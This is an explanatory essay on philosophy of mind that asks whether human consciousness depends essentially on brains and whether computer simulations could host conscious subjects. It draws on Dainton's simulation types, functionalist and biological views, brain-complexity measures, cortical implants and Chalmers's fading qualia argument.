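# Does human consciousness depend essentially on brains, and could a simulation produce conscious subjects?

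## What does it mean to say that consciousness does not depend essentially on brains?

Consciousness here means subjective experience. Tasting chocolate or scraping a knee feels a certain way to the person it happens to, and philosophers describe this by saying there is something it is like to be a conscious creature. A stream of consciousness is a continuous succession of experiences belonging to one subject. Every uncontroversial example comes from an animal with a brain, and philosophers have long disagreed about what follows from that. Perhaps only brains can produce experience, or perhaps experience just happened to evolve in brains and a computer running a good enough model of a brain might have it too.

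In *Natural evil*, the philosopher Barry Dainton defines a Type-1 simulation, beginning with the condition that ordinary human consciousness is "not essentially dependent upon human brains". The rest of the definition depends on this condition. In a Type-1 simulation, programmable machines produce streams of consciousness, including some of the kind people ordinarily have, and precisely control their character. A powerful enough system sustains very large numbers of subjects in a shared virtual world. Dainton uses the idea to address why a good God would allow earthquakes and childhood cancers, suggesting that our world may be the work of a technologically advanced society rather than of God directly. His earlier paper *Innocence Lost* (2002) calls a stream that comes from running a program an S-simulation (S for soft) and contrasts it with an H-simulation (H for hard), in which someone artificially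 controls a living brain.

The definition packs together at least five claims:

1. Experience of the human kind can occur without a human brain.
2. A programmable machine can produce experience.
3. Whoever programs the machine can control what the experience is like.
4. The experience can be like ours.
5. Many such subjects can share one virtual world.

None of the claims in this list implies the next, though it is easy to reason as if each did. Immaterial souls, if there are any, might have experiences without brains, and so might aliens with quite different living tissue, but neither case would show that a program can produce experience. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher behind the best-known argument that we may be living in a simulation, made roughly this mistake. He argued from substrate independence, the claim that the same conscious states can occur in many kinds of physical material,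 to the possibility of running a human mind on a fast computer. Richard Wilson, a reader of the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, replied that a mind could do without neurons and still not be software, which is right as a point of logic.

A machine could produce experience without giving its makers much control over it. If they had copied a brain neuron by neuron, they might not know which part of the code to alter to turn a toothache into the taste of coffee. Other makers might have excellent control over experiences that no human has ever had, but be unable to produce human ones. A machine might also produce a perfectly human stream of consciousness, but only one, for a single subject who meets mere appearances of other people. Dainton contrasts solitary simulations of this sort with communal ones. In a communal Type-1 world, a table is only a set of dispositions to produce certain experiences,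 but other subjects will agree that it is there if they look, so the machine has to keep many streams consistent with one another.

The question is also about human consciousness. If a Martian without neurons felt pain, that would show that experience in general does not require a brain like ours, but the kind of experience humans have might still require one.

### How strong is the dependence?

In its weakest sense, the claim that consciousness depends on brains means that brains in fact cause our experience. Hardly anyone disputes this. Dainton remarks that no contemporary dualist would deny that the course of our sensory experience depends on neural activity. A stronger claim is that the laws of nature allow experience only where there is a brain. The strongest claim, and the only one that amounts to essential dependence in the strict sense, is that no possible world, whatever its laws,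 contains experience without a brain.

Read literally, Dainton's opening condition requires only that some possible world has human experience without human brains. This is a weak requirement. If there could be a universe with strange laws in which clouds have experiences like ours, then human-type consciousness does not depend essentially on brains, but every computer on Earth might still feel nothing. For a Type-1 simulation to run in our universe, the laws of our universe have to allow experience without brains, and specifically in programmable machines. So the simulation case depends on the stronger claim that the laws of nature do not require brains for experience. That claim implies that consciousness does not depend essentially on brains, since whatever the laws allow is possible, but the lack of essential dependence does not imply that our laws allow experience without brains.

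In a passage that Dainton quotes, Bostrom says that substrate independence need not be a necessary truth for his argument to work, as long as a computer running a suitable program would in fact be conscious.

*Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Consciousness and the Intermediate Level Fallacy* quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who closed a 2001 symposium on machine consciousness by saying that "we know of no fundamental law" forbidding subjective feelings in artefacts. That is fair, but it is poor evidence that the laws of nature allow such feelings, because physicists know of no law that ties any arrangement of matter, including neurons, to feeling.

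When we ask whether our own world is a simulation, the relevant laws are those of the universe containing the computer, which might differ from the ones we observe. Dainton makes a similar point about miniature worlds, arguing that even if our laws ruled out human consciousness in anything much smaller than a brain, the laws of the underlying reality might not.

### What the main positions imply for a simulated brain

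Suppose scientists measure a brain in whatever detail turns out to matter, run the resulting model on a computer, and connect it to a real or virtual body. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes such a case, in which each neuron and any other relevant part of the brain has a computational counterpart that perfectly duplicates its inputs and outputs. Would there be anything it is like to be this system?

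Reductive functionalists hold that a simulated brain would be conscious if it really had a brain's functional organisation, the pattern of cause and effect among inputs, internal states and outputs. They define a mental state by its causal role, regardless of what the system is made of. Pain, for example, is whatever state injury typically causes and that in turn causes wincing, avoidance and a wish for it to stop. On this view, as Dainton puts it, computers that replicate the organisation "simply cannot fail to be conscious".

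Computational functionalism is narrower than functionalism. It holds that the relevant functional roles are computational, so carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) attributes much confusion to conflating the two. The narrower thesis rests on several claims that can each be disputed separately. The paper leaves open whether the brain's dynamics are computable in the relevant sense and, if they are, whether any hardware we could build could simulate them in practice.

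It also matters which computations count as the same. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that two procedures can sort the same list by different steps. A functionalist might require only the same inputs and outputs, or the same steps as well. A simulation that follows the brain's own workings closely enough should count as performing the same computation as the brain by either standard, which is one reason philosophers like the example. Campero and colleagues also show that computational functionalism does not imply that digital machines can be conscious, nor the reverse. Someone may hold that the mind is an analog computation, which works with continuously varying quantities, and so deny that any digital machine is conscious. Someone else may reject computational functionalism and still accept conscious digital machines, as long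 as their hardware meets certain architectural conditions.

Chalmers defends a non-reductive functionalism, on which experiences are something over and above physical states but laws of nature tie them to functional organisation. In the 1996 formulation that Dainton quotes, any system with the same fine-grained organisation as a conscious system "will have qualitatively identical experiences". On this view, the simulated brain has the original's experiences under our laws of nature, though a world with other laws might contain the same organisation with no experience at all. Campero and colleagues conclude more generally that dualism by itself is no objection to conscious computers. Chalmers argues partly that nobody has any idea how either silicon or neurons could be conscious, so the gap in explanation is "just as wide in both cases". A critic can accept this and still object that we know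 from our own case that neurons somehow support consciousness, while we have no such knowledge about silicon. Chalmers replies that we know of no difference in principle between the two that would make one suitable and the other not.

According to the identity theory, experiences are brain states, much as lightning is an electrical discharge. If pain is a certain kind of neural activity, a computer that models the activity has no pain, because it has no neurons. Many philosophers also hold that a true identity of this kind is true in every possible world. If they are right, the identity theory implies that consciousness depends essentially on brains in the full sense. But the physical property that is identical to an experience might turn out to be one that chips can share, perhaps some pattern of electrical activity, in which case the experience would not require neurons.

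Biological naturalists hold that consciousness depends on properties of living systems that running a program does not supply. John Searle, whom Dainton cites as the leading example, ties human consciousness closely to biological processes in the brain and denies that it can be duplicated digitally. As *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) points out, this implies that prevailing approaches based on computer chips will never give rise to consciousness. On this view, a simulated brain is not conscious, but an artificial system with the right living properties might be.

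Biological naturalists differ on how strong this dependence is. Campero and colleagues consider the view that consciousness requires some special inner nature of carbon, but suspect that defenders of biology would more often say carbon is just a better building material. Carbon oxidizes to a gas, for example, whereas a silicon duplicate of a person would breathe out sand in our atmosphere. If carbon is only a better building material, then living tissue is a practical requirement for consciousness rather than an essential one.

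Substance dualists, following Descartes, believe that experiences are states of an immaterial soul. Dainton calls this perhaps the most secure defence against computer consciousness, since copying the brain's organisation leaves out the soul that has the experiences. Yet this position also makes brains less essential to consciousness than any of the others does. A substance dualist can accept that disembodied souls could have streams of consciousness just like ours, while denying that a machine can produce experience. They could also accept machine consciousness by positing a law that provides every suitably organised computer with a soul.

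### How opinion divides

Two surveys give a rough idea of how many people hold these views. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers put 100 questions to 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. For *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026) questioned 247 people who had registered for one of two consciousness conferences in 2025, most of them neuroscientists, philosophers and psychologists. The philosophers' percentages below come from PhilPapers' *Survey Results* and include those who only lean towards an answer. Both surveys allowed more than one answer to some questions.

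| Question as worded | Respondents | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Consciousness: dualism, eliminativism, functionalism, identity theory, or panpsychism?" | 1,020 philosophers, 2020 | Functionalism 33%, dualism 22%, identity theory 13%, panpsychism 8%, eliminativism 5%, other 29% |
| "Other minds (for which groups are some members conscious?)" | 1,092 philosophers, 2020 | Future AI systems: 39% for, 27% against |
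| "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" | 1,016 philosophers, 2020 | Survival 27%, death 54%, other 19% |
| "For which of these groups are some members conscious?" | 247 conference registrants, 2025 | Future AI systems: 39% |
| "Which of these theories of consciousness do you find most promising?" | 247 conference registrants, 2025 | Global workspace 39%, biological 33%, functionalist 19%, computational 19%, dualist 7% (among others) |

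(Panpsychists think that consciousness is a basic feature of matter, and eliminativists that there is strictly no such thing. Global workspace theorists think that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely.)

No position has a majority among the philosophers. According to PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, the organisers assigned each of the more specialised questions, including those on consciousness, other minds and uploading, to only a sixth of participants, which would be about 300 people, and let the others answer if they wished. Most of the answers to these three questions therefore came from volunteers.

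The matching 39% for future AI systems is probably a coincidence. The philosophers could reject the idea, and about a quarter did, while about a third neither accepted nor rejected it. The conference registrants could only tick a box or leave it blank, so the other 61% were not necessarily opposed. Neither survey asked about a faithful simulation of a human brain, which is a stronger candidate for consciousness than AI systems in general.

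The uploading figures are weaker evidence against conscious simulations than they appear. Chalmers distinguishes whether an upload would be conscious from whether it would be you, and a philosopher who answered "death" may have been thinking only of the second question. The 33% support for biological theories is higher than the support for either "functionalist" or "computational" theories, but global workspace theory, the most popular answer, can be held as a functionalist theory. Still, the biological view is plainly not a fringe one among people who study consciousness.

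### Dainton's own view of conscious machines

Dainton coined the term "Type-1 simulation", but he has never been enthusiastic about the idea of conscious computers. In 2002 he rejected functionalism, arguing that it leaves out the intrinsic qualities of experience, which are what make it experience. He found the functionalist reply that those qualities are irrelevant or illusory entirely unpersuasive, and he treated Chalmers's non-reductive functionalism as at best a possible solution. He thought that if materialism is true, human-type consciousness may well require a human-type brain or something biologically similar, and that consciousness in silicon is a possibility, but in all likelihood a "quite remote" one.

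"Remote" seems too strong given his reasons. His main premise is that we do not know which features of the brain's physical processes are responsible for consciousness, which is a good reason to be unsure whether chips could have those features. To justify a low probability, he would also need a reason to think that the features are found only in living tissue, and he offers none in 2002.

In the later paper he no longer gives a probability. He writes that philosophers of mind remain "hopelessly divided" on whether computation is enough, and he lists the camps without choosing among them. He first suggests that readers follow their own views: those who are confident that computers can be conscious may take Type-1 simulations seriously, those who are certain that they cannot should dismiss them, and the undecided should stay agnostic. *AI and Consciousness* ends up agnostic, on the grounds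 that we don't know whether experience requires intricate biological processes that no chip could replicate.

Dainton then complicates his own suggestion by arguing that someone who is certain that a good God exists, and who finds every other explanation of natural evil worse, has a reason to reconsider any doubts about conscious machines. This is a fair point about consistency among beliefs, but it can only persuade a reader who already has those religious convictions, and it provides no evidence about what computers can do.

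His other way of handling the disagreement is to avoid it, since only a Type-1 simulation requires experience without a brain. In a Type-2 simulation, machines connect to human brains and control what their owners experience, so nobody has to believe that a computer produces consciousness by itself. Even a Cartesian dualist could accept this, because the device could induce a virtual world in the soul through the brain. A Type-3 simulation is an artificial physical world whose inhabitants take it for the real one, as in *The Truman Show*, where the hero has an ordinary body and brain but has grown up on a television set under a dome that he believes is the sky.

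## What does the link between brain and experience show, and can a machine control it?

General anaesthesia is the most familiar sign that human experience depends on the brain. A drug acts on the nervous system, and the patient later remembers nothing of the hours that followed. Not every anaesthetic does this, though. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* uses data from 15 healthy volunteers anaesthetised with xenon, propofol or ketamine. Those given xenon or propofol recalled no experience on waking, while those given ketamine always reported dreams. So a person can be unresponsive and still conscious, and whether they are seems to depend on what the drug has done to their brain.

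Local brain damage gives more detailed evidence. Injury to one part of the visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain that handles sight, can remove colour from everything a person sees. Damage elsewhere can take away the ability to perceive movement or recognise faces while leaving the rest of vision largely intact. A practical consequence, according to *Advances in neuroprostheses*, is that implants in the visual cortex may suit most forms of acquired blindness, but not blindness caused by injury to the cortex itself.

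Consciousness does not seem to be located in one part of the brain. Lesions of the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, typically cause immediate coma, but people with an intact brainstem can also lose consciousness. According to *Illuminating consciousness*, no single region is both necessary and sufficient for waking consciousness.

### A measure of brain complexity

Doctors usually find out whether someone was conscious by asking them, but some patients cannot answer. After severe brain injury, some people open their eyes and seem awake but make only reflex movements. Neurologists call this a vegetative state or unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. Others occasionally act purposefully and count as minimally conscious. The two conditions are difficult to tell apart at the bedside.

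The perturbational complexity index is an attempt to detect consciousness from brain activity alone. An operator uses a coil held against the scalp to deliver a brief magnetic pulse, which makes the neurons underneath fire, while electrodes across the scalp record how the rest of the cortex responds over the next 300 milliseconds. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues, 2020) describes the calculation. Researchers estimate which parts of the cortex responded at each moment and record the result as a grid, with a one where the activity was statistically significant and a zero elsewhere. They compress the grid by finding repeated patterns, as a computer compresses a file. They then divide its compressed size by its entropy, which depends on the proportion of ones, so that a response does not score highly merely for being widespread.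 They repeat this at several sites where they can, and keep the highest value.

The grid is easy to compress if the effect of the pulse stays where it started or if the pulse sets off the same slow wave everywhere. It is hard to compress only when distant regions affect one another and each responds in its own way.

Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, first measured the index in 150 people, some healthy and some with brain injuries, who could say whether they had been conscious. They found that a cutoff of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions without error, and then applied it to 81 patients who could not communicate. Sinitsyn and colleagues applied the same cutoff to 24 patients in Moscow, where the researchers who calculated the index did not know the diagnoses.

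| Condition | Casarotto and colleagues: above 0.31 | Sinitsyn and colleagues: above 0.31 |
|---|---|---|
| Awake, dreaming, or under ketamine | All | Not tested |
| Dreamless sleep, or under propofol, midazolam or xenon | None | Not tested |
| Minimally conscious | 36 of 38 | 11 of 12 |
| Vegetative or unresponsive | 9 of 43 | 4 of 11 |

(The Moscow group also had one patient who had emerged from the minimally conscious state and scored above the cutoff.)

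The perfect score in the first two rows slightly overstates the index's accuracy, because Casarotto and colleagues chose the cutoff that best separated those same people. The minimally conscious patients are the better test, and the index did well with them in both groups.

Nobody knows whether the 13 unresponsive patients with high scores are conscious but unable to show it, or whether the index is wrong about them. In Moscow, the four high scorers did no better on the bedside scale than the other seven patients. Six months later, the team had news of three of them. One had become minimally conscious and two had not improved.

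Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues (2018), in *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain*, attribute the injured brain's simple response to moments when cortical neurons fall silent, as they do in deep sleep, which breaks the chain of cause and effect. The same thing can happen in one part of an awake person's brain. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (Ziemann, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of magnetic stimulation, describes stroke patients in whom a pulse near the damaged tissue set off a sleep-like slow wave, confined to the injured side. This abnormality was associated with the patients' initial difficulty in moving.

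### Dreams at low complexity

To calibrate the index, researchers had to rely on people's reports of their own experience, but people forget, and propofol in particular impairs memory. Bajwa, Nilsen and colleagues (2025), in *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures*, tried to avoid this problem by waking people in the middle of sedation and immediately asking what they had experienced. They sedated 20 volunteers with propofol so deeply that rousing them took a hard squeeze of the shoulder muscle and a loud call of their name, and woke them 52 times in all.

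Twenty-three of the awakenings produced no usable answer. Answers from 24 of the other 29 suggested some experience, and several were vivid ("I was part of that wolf pack"). The volunteers could repeat a short list of words and rarely made up answers to trick questions, which is some reason to believe their reports.

Yet their brain responses were simple. On a faster variant of the index, with a different scale, the average score fell from about 54 when they were awake to 22 under sedation, and it was no higher before they reported dreaming than before they reported no experience. This null result is weak by itself, since only five awakenings produced a report of no experience. The magnetic recordings also ended at least a minute before each awakening, so a short dream could have started after them. Even so, Bajwa and colleagues recommend that researchers stop describing low-complexity states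 as unconscious, and that seems right. Although a high score is good evidence that a person is conscious, a low score is much weaker evidence that they are not.

The index also does not measure how conscious someone is. Ziemann and colleagues report that it is lower on average in people with schizophrenia than in healthy people, yet nobody would conclude that those with schizophrenia are less than fully conscious.

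### What evidence from brains can establish

These findings make it very hard to deny that human experience depends on what the brain is doing. A living brain is not enough, since during dreamless sleep all the neurons are still alive but their activity has changed.

Studies of sleep, anaesthesia and brain damage don't show that only the pattern of activity matters and the material is irrelevant. An anaesthetic changes the chemistry and electrical behaviour of cells as well as the overall pattern, so a biological naturalist can say that the cellular changes are the important ones. And in every case the pattern, whether simple or complex, occurs in neurons. To separate the two explanations, a study would have to keep the pattern and change the material, perhaps by replacing neurons with artificial parts, and none of these studies does that.

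A biologist who had only ever studied birds could show beyond reasonable doubt that their flight depends on feathers, because a plucked bird can't fly, and she might work out which feathers matter. But she couldn't tell from this whether other animals could fly without feathers, as bats do.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suspects that consciousness depends on electrical oscillations in living neurons. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that even if human consciousness is based on such oscillations, it doesn't follow that every conscious system needs them. That is correct, but it also doesn't follow that other systems can be conscious without them, and the clinical evidence doesn't settle the question.

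We could calculate some version of the complexity index for a computer and check whether it exceeds 0.31, but it would be hard to know what the result meant. The cutoff comes from measurements of human cortex, in people whose reports let researchers match scores to experience. As Bajwa and colleagues explain, researchers designed such measures as rough stand-ins for a quantity in integrated information theory, whose supporters have their own reasons for doubting that computers are conscious. Someone who accepts that theory may have grounds for applying its measures to machines, but the index's success in hospital patients does not provide those grounds.

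The evidence does not refute dualism either. In *Innocence Lost*, Dainton argues that dualists should accept that the mind depends on the brain for more than what we see and hear. Alcohol makes it harder to think clearly. Brain damage can change someone's personality or permanently destroy particular memories, which suggests that the brain stores the information behind memories. A dualist can accept all of this and hold that the soul has the experiences while the brain shapes them, although the clinical evidence does not favour this view over the view that the brain produces experiences.

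### Experiences on demand

Stimulating the cortex can also produce experiences. Brain surgeons often keep patients awake while they operate, since the brain itself feels no pain. From the 1930s, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield touched the exposed cortex of such patients with an electrode and asked what they noticed. Depending on where he touched, they reported tingling, flashes of light, sounds and, occasionally, what seemed to be a remembered scene.

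Most recent work has involved blind people. In the 1960s Brindley and Lewin showed that electrodes on the surface of the visual cortex could produce phosphenes, points of light that a person sees with nothing in front of the eyes to cause them. Later groups inserted fine electrodes into the tissue, which takes much less current and allows the electrodes to sit closer together.

*Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* describes a 57-year-old woman who had been completely blind for 16 years. Surgeons implanted a grid of 96 electrodes, each 1.5 millimetres long, near the back of the right side of her brain. When stimulated, 88 of them produced phosphenes, which are perceived spots of light, with an average current of about 67 microamperes. Electrodes 0.4 millimetres apart could produce separate spots. After training, she could recognise letters such as I, L, C, V and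 O from patterns of phosphenes, and she located objects with complete accuracy in one set of tasks. The surgeons removed the grid after six months without complications.

Other systems have given broadly similar results. According to *Advances in neuroprostheses*, blind people using the 60-electrode Orion implant could find fist-sized targets and detect a moving bar. In monkeys, researchers have used up to 1,024 channels and produced phosphenes that seemed to move, whose direction was classified with 70–80% accuracy. The review still describes phosphenes as far from the rich structure of natural vision.

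*The unexpected sight* (Alfaro, Soo and colleagues, 2026) reports an unplanned case in a 65-year-old man who had been blind for more than three years because of damage to both optic nerves. He received a 100-electrode grid. Two days after surgery, while the team was looking for the currents that would produce phosphenes, he said he could see lights and movement in front of him. The researchers knew that implants of this kind can cause spontaneous visual sensations, so they explained this and tried to reassure him. When he insisted, one of them began moving their arms, and he described the position correctly every time.

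He eventually read large letters with the implant switched off. The team reports that his two-eyed vision was 23 times better than baseline after six months, though still in the range the World Health Organization classes as blindness. Eighteen months after surgeons removed the implant, his vision was still 11 times better than baseline.

The patient's recovered sight came through his own eyes, so this is not an example of a machine controlling experience. It is also a single case, so the cause is uncertain. Even if the stimulation was responsible, its operators neither intended nor expected the recovery, so they did not control the change in what he could experience.

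Alfaro and colleagues say that no cortical visual prosthesis is yet available for clinical use. Researchers still do not know which strength, frequency and shape of pulse will produce a given visual experience, and brains differ between people. Direct stimulation can also cause seizures. In *The Role of Scalp EEG Recordings During Cortical Visual Prosthesis Testing*, Stephan, Troyk and colleagues (2025) address this risk with recordings from the scalp.

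Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, has made larger promises for its own visual implant, Blindsight. In March 2025 Musk predicted that a person would receive one before the end of that year. Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles* reported in late 2026 that no patient had received one, and that the company had published results only in monkeys. American regulators have given Blindsight a designation meant to speed up development, but IBTimes UK's *'Superhuman Capabilities'* notes that the designation does not establish that the implant is safe or that it works.

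### Simulation with a living brain

In *Innocence Lost*, Dainton counts an experience as simulated if someone produces it by non-standard methods in a controlled way, and he allows the degree of control to vary. By this definition, a phosphene from an electrode is already a simulated experience. It is also a real one, because the woman with the 96 electrodes really saw a point of light.

Dainton distinguishes partial from complete simulation. In a partial simulation, only some aspects of experience are artificial. You might keep your own memories and character but find yourself in an artificial environment, or you might wake up in your own bed and see your own room but have the memories, beliefs and personality of Napoleon. In a complete simulation, every part of experience is artificial, including your sense of who you are.

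In his H-simulations, this happens to a living brain. In his main example, people have implants that grow with them from childhood. The implants stimulate the sensory areas of the cortex to produce a virtual scene, detect the person's intended movements, and pass these to a virtual body. Someone could fly a plane through narrow mountain passes while lying still on a couch. The implants might also supply false memories, so that the person believed they were an experienced pilot, or an ordinary person living in the early twenty-first century.

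The other method is a drug. Dainton observes that people build detailed, convincing worlds in ordinary dreams with almost no effort, often from very little material. Someone who has watched a film set in the seventeenth century may dream of the period in far more depth than the film provided. So after some reading or video to set the scene, a future drug might only need to put people safely into a dream-like state and let them steer its general direction, while their brains supplied the detail. A drug would give less precise control than implants but require much less knowledge of how the brain works.

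Dainton considers H-simulations a real possibility "irrespective of the position one adopts in the philosophy of mind". This is nearly right, because H-simulations still involve a living brain. His Type-2 simulations avoid the dispute about computers for the same reason.

He discusses a possible materialist objection that so many implants might stop the brain from producing consciousness at all. He replies that the implants would only trigger the neurons that produce experience, not replace them, and that we already know how to do this on a small scale. The visual implants give his reply limited support, since people with a hundred electrodes in their cortex remain fully conscious.

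Complete simulation is easier to doubt. A dualist who thinks that the soul reasons and chooses partly on its own could accept that a machine might control every sight and sound, but deny that it could control every thought. Dainton's evidence from alcohol and brain damage counts against this view, but it mostly shows that the brain can impair thinking, which is different from making someone think a particular thought.

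Godfrey-Smith raises a different problem. Some experiences, such as a hot shower or a skateboard crash, may involve the body in a way that goes beyond ordinary signals to the brain. The brain itself may have to warm up and get jolted around, not just represent warmth and motion. Chalmers takes this possibility seriously but suspects that an advanced simulator would be able to deal with it. If he is wrong, some experiences would need more than an implant, but this hardly threatens the idea that a machine could control most of what a person sees, hears and remembers.

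### How far are points of light from a controlled life?

Current implants are very far from controlling a person's whole experience. Each human optic nerve has roughly a million fibres, while the implants that have worked in people have about a hundred electrodes and cover a small part of one sense. A complete simulation would also need to produce touch, hearing, balance, hunger, mood and memory, keep them all consistent with one another from moment to moment, and stop the person from sensing their real surroundings.

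Some of the other components exist in crude form. Neuralink's other implant, Telepathy, reads activity in the motor cortex, and people with paralysis use it to move a cursor or play video games. The company's trials had 21 participants at the end of January 2026, according to Clubic. The implants Dainton described in 2002 also had to detect intended movements, which has turned out to be easier than his other requirement, producing a convincing scene.

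Producing artificial experiences with drugs may be closer than doing it with implants. Ketamine already produces dreams reliably in unresponsive people, and propofol seems to do so more often than anaesthetists used to think, but neither drug gives control over what people dream. Dainton also suspects that his dreams are less vivid and detailed than his waking life, so a drug that produced only ordinary dreams might not make an artificial life pass for a real one.

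Dainton supports his optimism by pointing out that organ transplants and genetic engineering would have seemed miraculous a century earlier. That is a reason not to call H-simulations impossible, but it doesn't tell us when to expect them, or whether more work would give us fine control of memory and belief. After more than half a century of serious research, visual prostheses can convey only a handful of letters. Still, the obstacles seem to be practical problems with electrodes and maps of the brain, and the evidence doesn't suggest a point beyond which stimulation must stop working.

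However good this technology becomes, a living brain will still be producing the experience. If engineers someday gave a volunteer an entire invented life, they would show only that a machine can control a human stream of consciousness. An S-simulation requires a machine that can produce one without a brain.

Success with brains might help in one way. If an accurate simulation of a brain were conscious, and its experiences matched the original's, then what surgeons had learned about which neurons produce which sensations would presumably apply to the simulated neurons too, so programmers could look up where to stimulate. But this assumes that the simulated brain has experiences, and experiments with electrodes in living people can't show that it does.

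## Would experience survive if neurons were replaced by artificial parts?

Studies of living brains can't separate the pattern of activity from the neurons that carry it, so philosophers have tried to do this with thought experiments that keep a brain's functional organisation the same but replace its neurons with something else.

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), the philosopher Ned Block described a case in which experience seems to be absent. He starts from the idea that a machine table could describe a mind. This table lists the rules that determine a system's output and next state from its current state and input. His example is a machine that sells a Coke for a dime. A nickel puts the machine into a waiting state, and another nickel makes it release a Coke and return to its first state.

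A person would need a far longer table. Block imagines that the government of China gives each of a billion citizens a two-way radio and one rule to carry out. Satellites display the current state in letters that everyone can see. When the display and the incoming signal match a citizen's rule, that citizen radios the output it specifies to an artificial body and changes the display. For an hour, the nation and the body together follow the same table as you do, so the body yelps and hops if someone stamps on its foot.

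A functionalist who identifies pain with a state in the table has to accept that this system is in pain. Block doubts that the system experiences anything. He called this the absent qualia argument, after the philosophical term for the felt qualities of experience.

Block argues that the nation could have a mind even if it were far too slow to hold a conversation. We might meet intelligent aliens who looked almost motionless until we filmed them and sped up the film, and we wouldn't deny that they had minds. Size is a harder problem. In *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, Sayan (1987) reports a challenge from Paul and Patricia Churchland, who calculated that a table as complex as a mind would need at least 10^30,000,000 people. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Nobody can picture such a crowd, so our intuition about a billion people with radios may tell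 us very little.

But another version of the case avoids the Churchlands' number by having each citizen play the part of one neuron. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* concedes that China has too few people for this and that they would get bored and careless, but finds the story perfectly intelligible. If such a nation would have no mental states like ours, almost every variety of functionalism is false.

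Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, responds to the feeling that the nation wouldn't have experiences by pointing out that it seems just as odd for a hundred billion neurons to produce experience, and yet they do. Block had already replied, as critics also do about silicon, that our own case is evidence only about brains. The nation's yelps aren't evidence of experience either, because its designers built it to yelp when we would. We therefore have no evidence that the nation has experiences, but that isn't much evidence that it lacks them. Chalmers thinks we can do better by considering what would happen as a brain was gradually changed into something else.

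### The principle of organisational invariance

Chalmers defines a functional organisation by the number of parts, the possible states of each part, how each part's state depends on the inputs and on the earlier states of all the parts, and how the outputs depend on the parts' states. A physical system has the organisation if we can divide it into physical parts whose causal relations match this description exactly.

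Chalmers's non-reductive functionalism centres on a law he calls the principle of organisational invariance, under which systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences. "Fine-grained" means detailed enough to determine how the system would behave in any situation, and for a brain the level of individual neurons is probably sufficient. The systems must also be in matching states at the time. Otherwise the principle would imply that your sleeping twin, who has much the same organisation as you, shares your waking experiences.

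Chalmers intends this principle only as a law of nature, so he can accept that we can imagine a silicon duplicate of a person that has no experience. We can also imagine a world in which the theory of relativity is false, and physicists don't count that against the theory. Chalmers supports the principle with two thought experiments, which he offers as reasons to find it plausible rather than as proofs.

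### Fading qualia

The fading qualia argument starts by assuming that the principle is false:

1. Suppose that a silicon duplicate of a conscious person, with the same functional organisation, has no experience.
2. Surgeons could in principle turn the person into the duplicate by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The functional organisation would stay the same throughout.
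3. Somewhere along the way experience would end. It would either vanish suddenly when the surgeons replaced a single neuron, or fade over many replacements.
4. It is very unlikely that a single neuron could make the difference between rich experience and none.
5. If experience faded, there would be a stage at which the person was conscious and perfectly rational but wrong about nearly everything they were experiencing. This is also very unlikely.
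6. So a silicon duplicate of a conscious person would probably be conscious.

Each chip would need tiny converters to turn electrical signals and chemicals into digital signals and back. Once the surgeons had replaced two neighbouring neurons, the chips could communicate directly. Converters would therefore remain only at the edge of the artificial region, which would grow until no neurons were left.

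Chalmers imagines the original person at a basketball game, seeing bright red and yellow uniforms, hearing a roaring crowd and suffering from a throbbing headache. Joe, who is halfway through the replacements, might see only a pale pink, hear a distant rumble and feel a mild twinge. But Joe's functional organisation is the same as the original person's, so he talks excitedly about the bright uniforms and complains about the noise and his headache. He isn't lying, and as far as anyone can tell from how he thinks, he believes what he says.

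Chalmers objects that for experience to vanish suddenly during the replacement would require "brute discontinuities in the laws of nature" unlike any we find elsewhere. In *Mind Uploading*, he adds that if installing one component seemed to end experience, surgeons could install it in ten or more smaller pieces. Experience would then either fade over the pieces or vanish with one of them, and surgeons could divide that piece too.

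Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, discusses an attempt by Sebastián and Martínez to defend the idea that experience could disappear suddenly. They suggest that the vividness of experience might depend on the number of active neurons in the way some physical systems depend on temperature or load, with a tipping point beyond which vividness collapses to zero. Mogensen objects that they give no positive reason to think vividness works like this. Even in their equation, vividness passes through every intermediate value as it falls, so there would still briefly be someone like Joe, whose experience has faded but not disappeared.

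A common objection is that the argument resembles the paradox of the heap. If removing one grain from a heap of sand always left a heap, then a single grain would be a heap, which is absurd. Chalmers replies that he never claims that replacing one neuron can't matter. He allows for the possibility that experience fades in tiny steps, but rejects it only because of what it would imply about Joe.

John Searle, the biological naturalist, described how experience could fade without the subject being mistaken about it. As Chalmers quotes him, you might realise with horror that you were going blind and try to tell the doctors, but hear your own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that there is nowhere for the horror to occur. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when they supported thoughts about basketball, and Searle can hardly suppose that the chips are horrified.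 A Cartesian dualist could place the horror in the soul, but Searle isn't that kind of dualist, so the reply seems to succeed against him.

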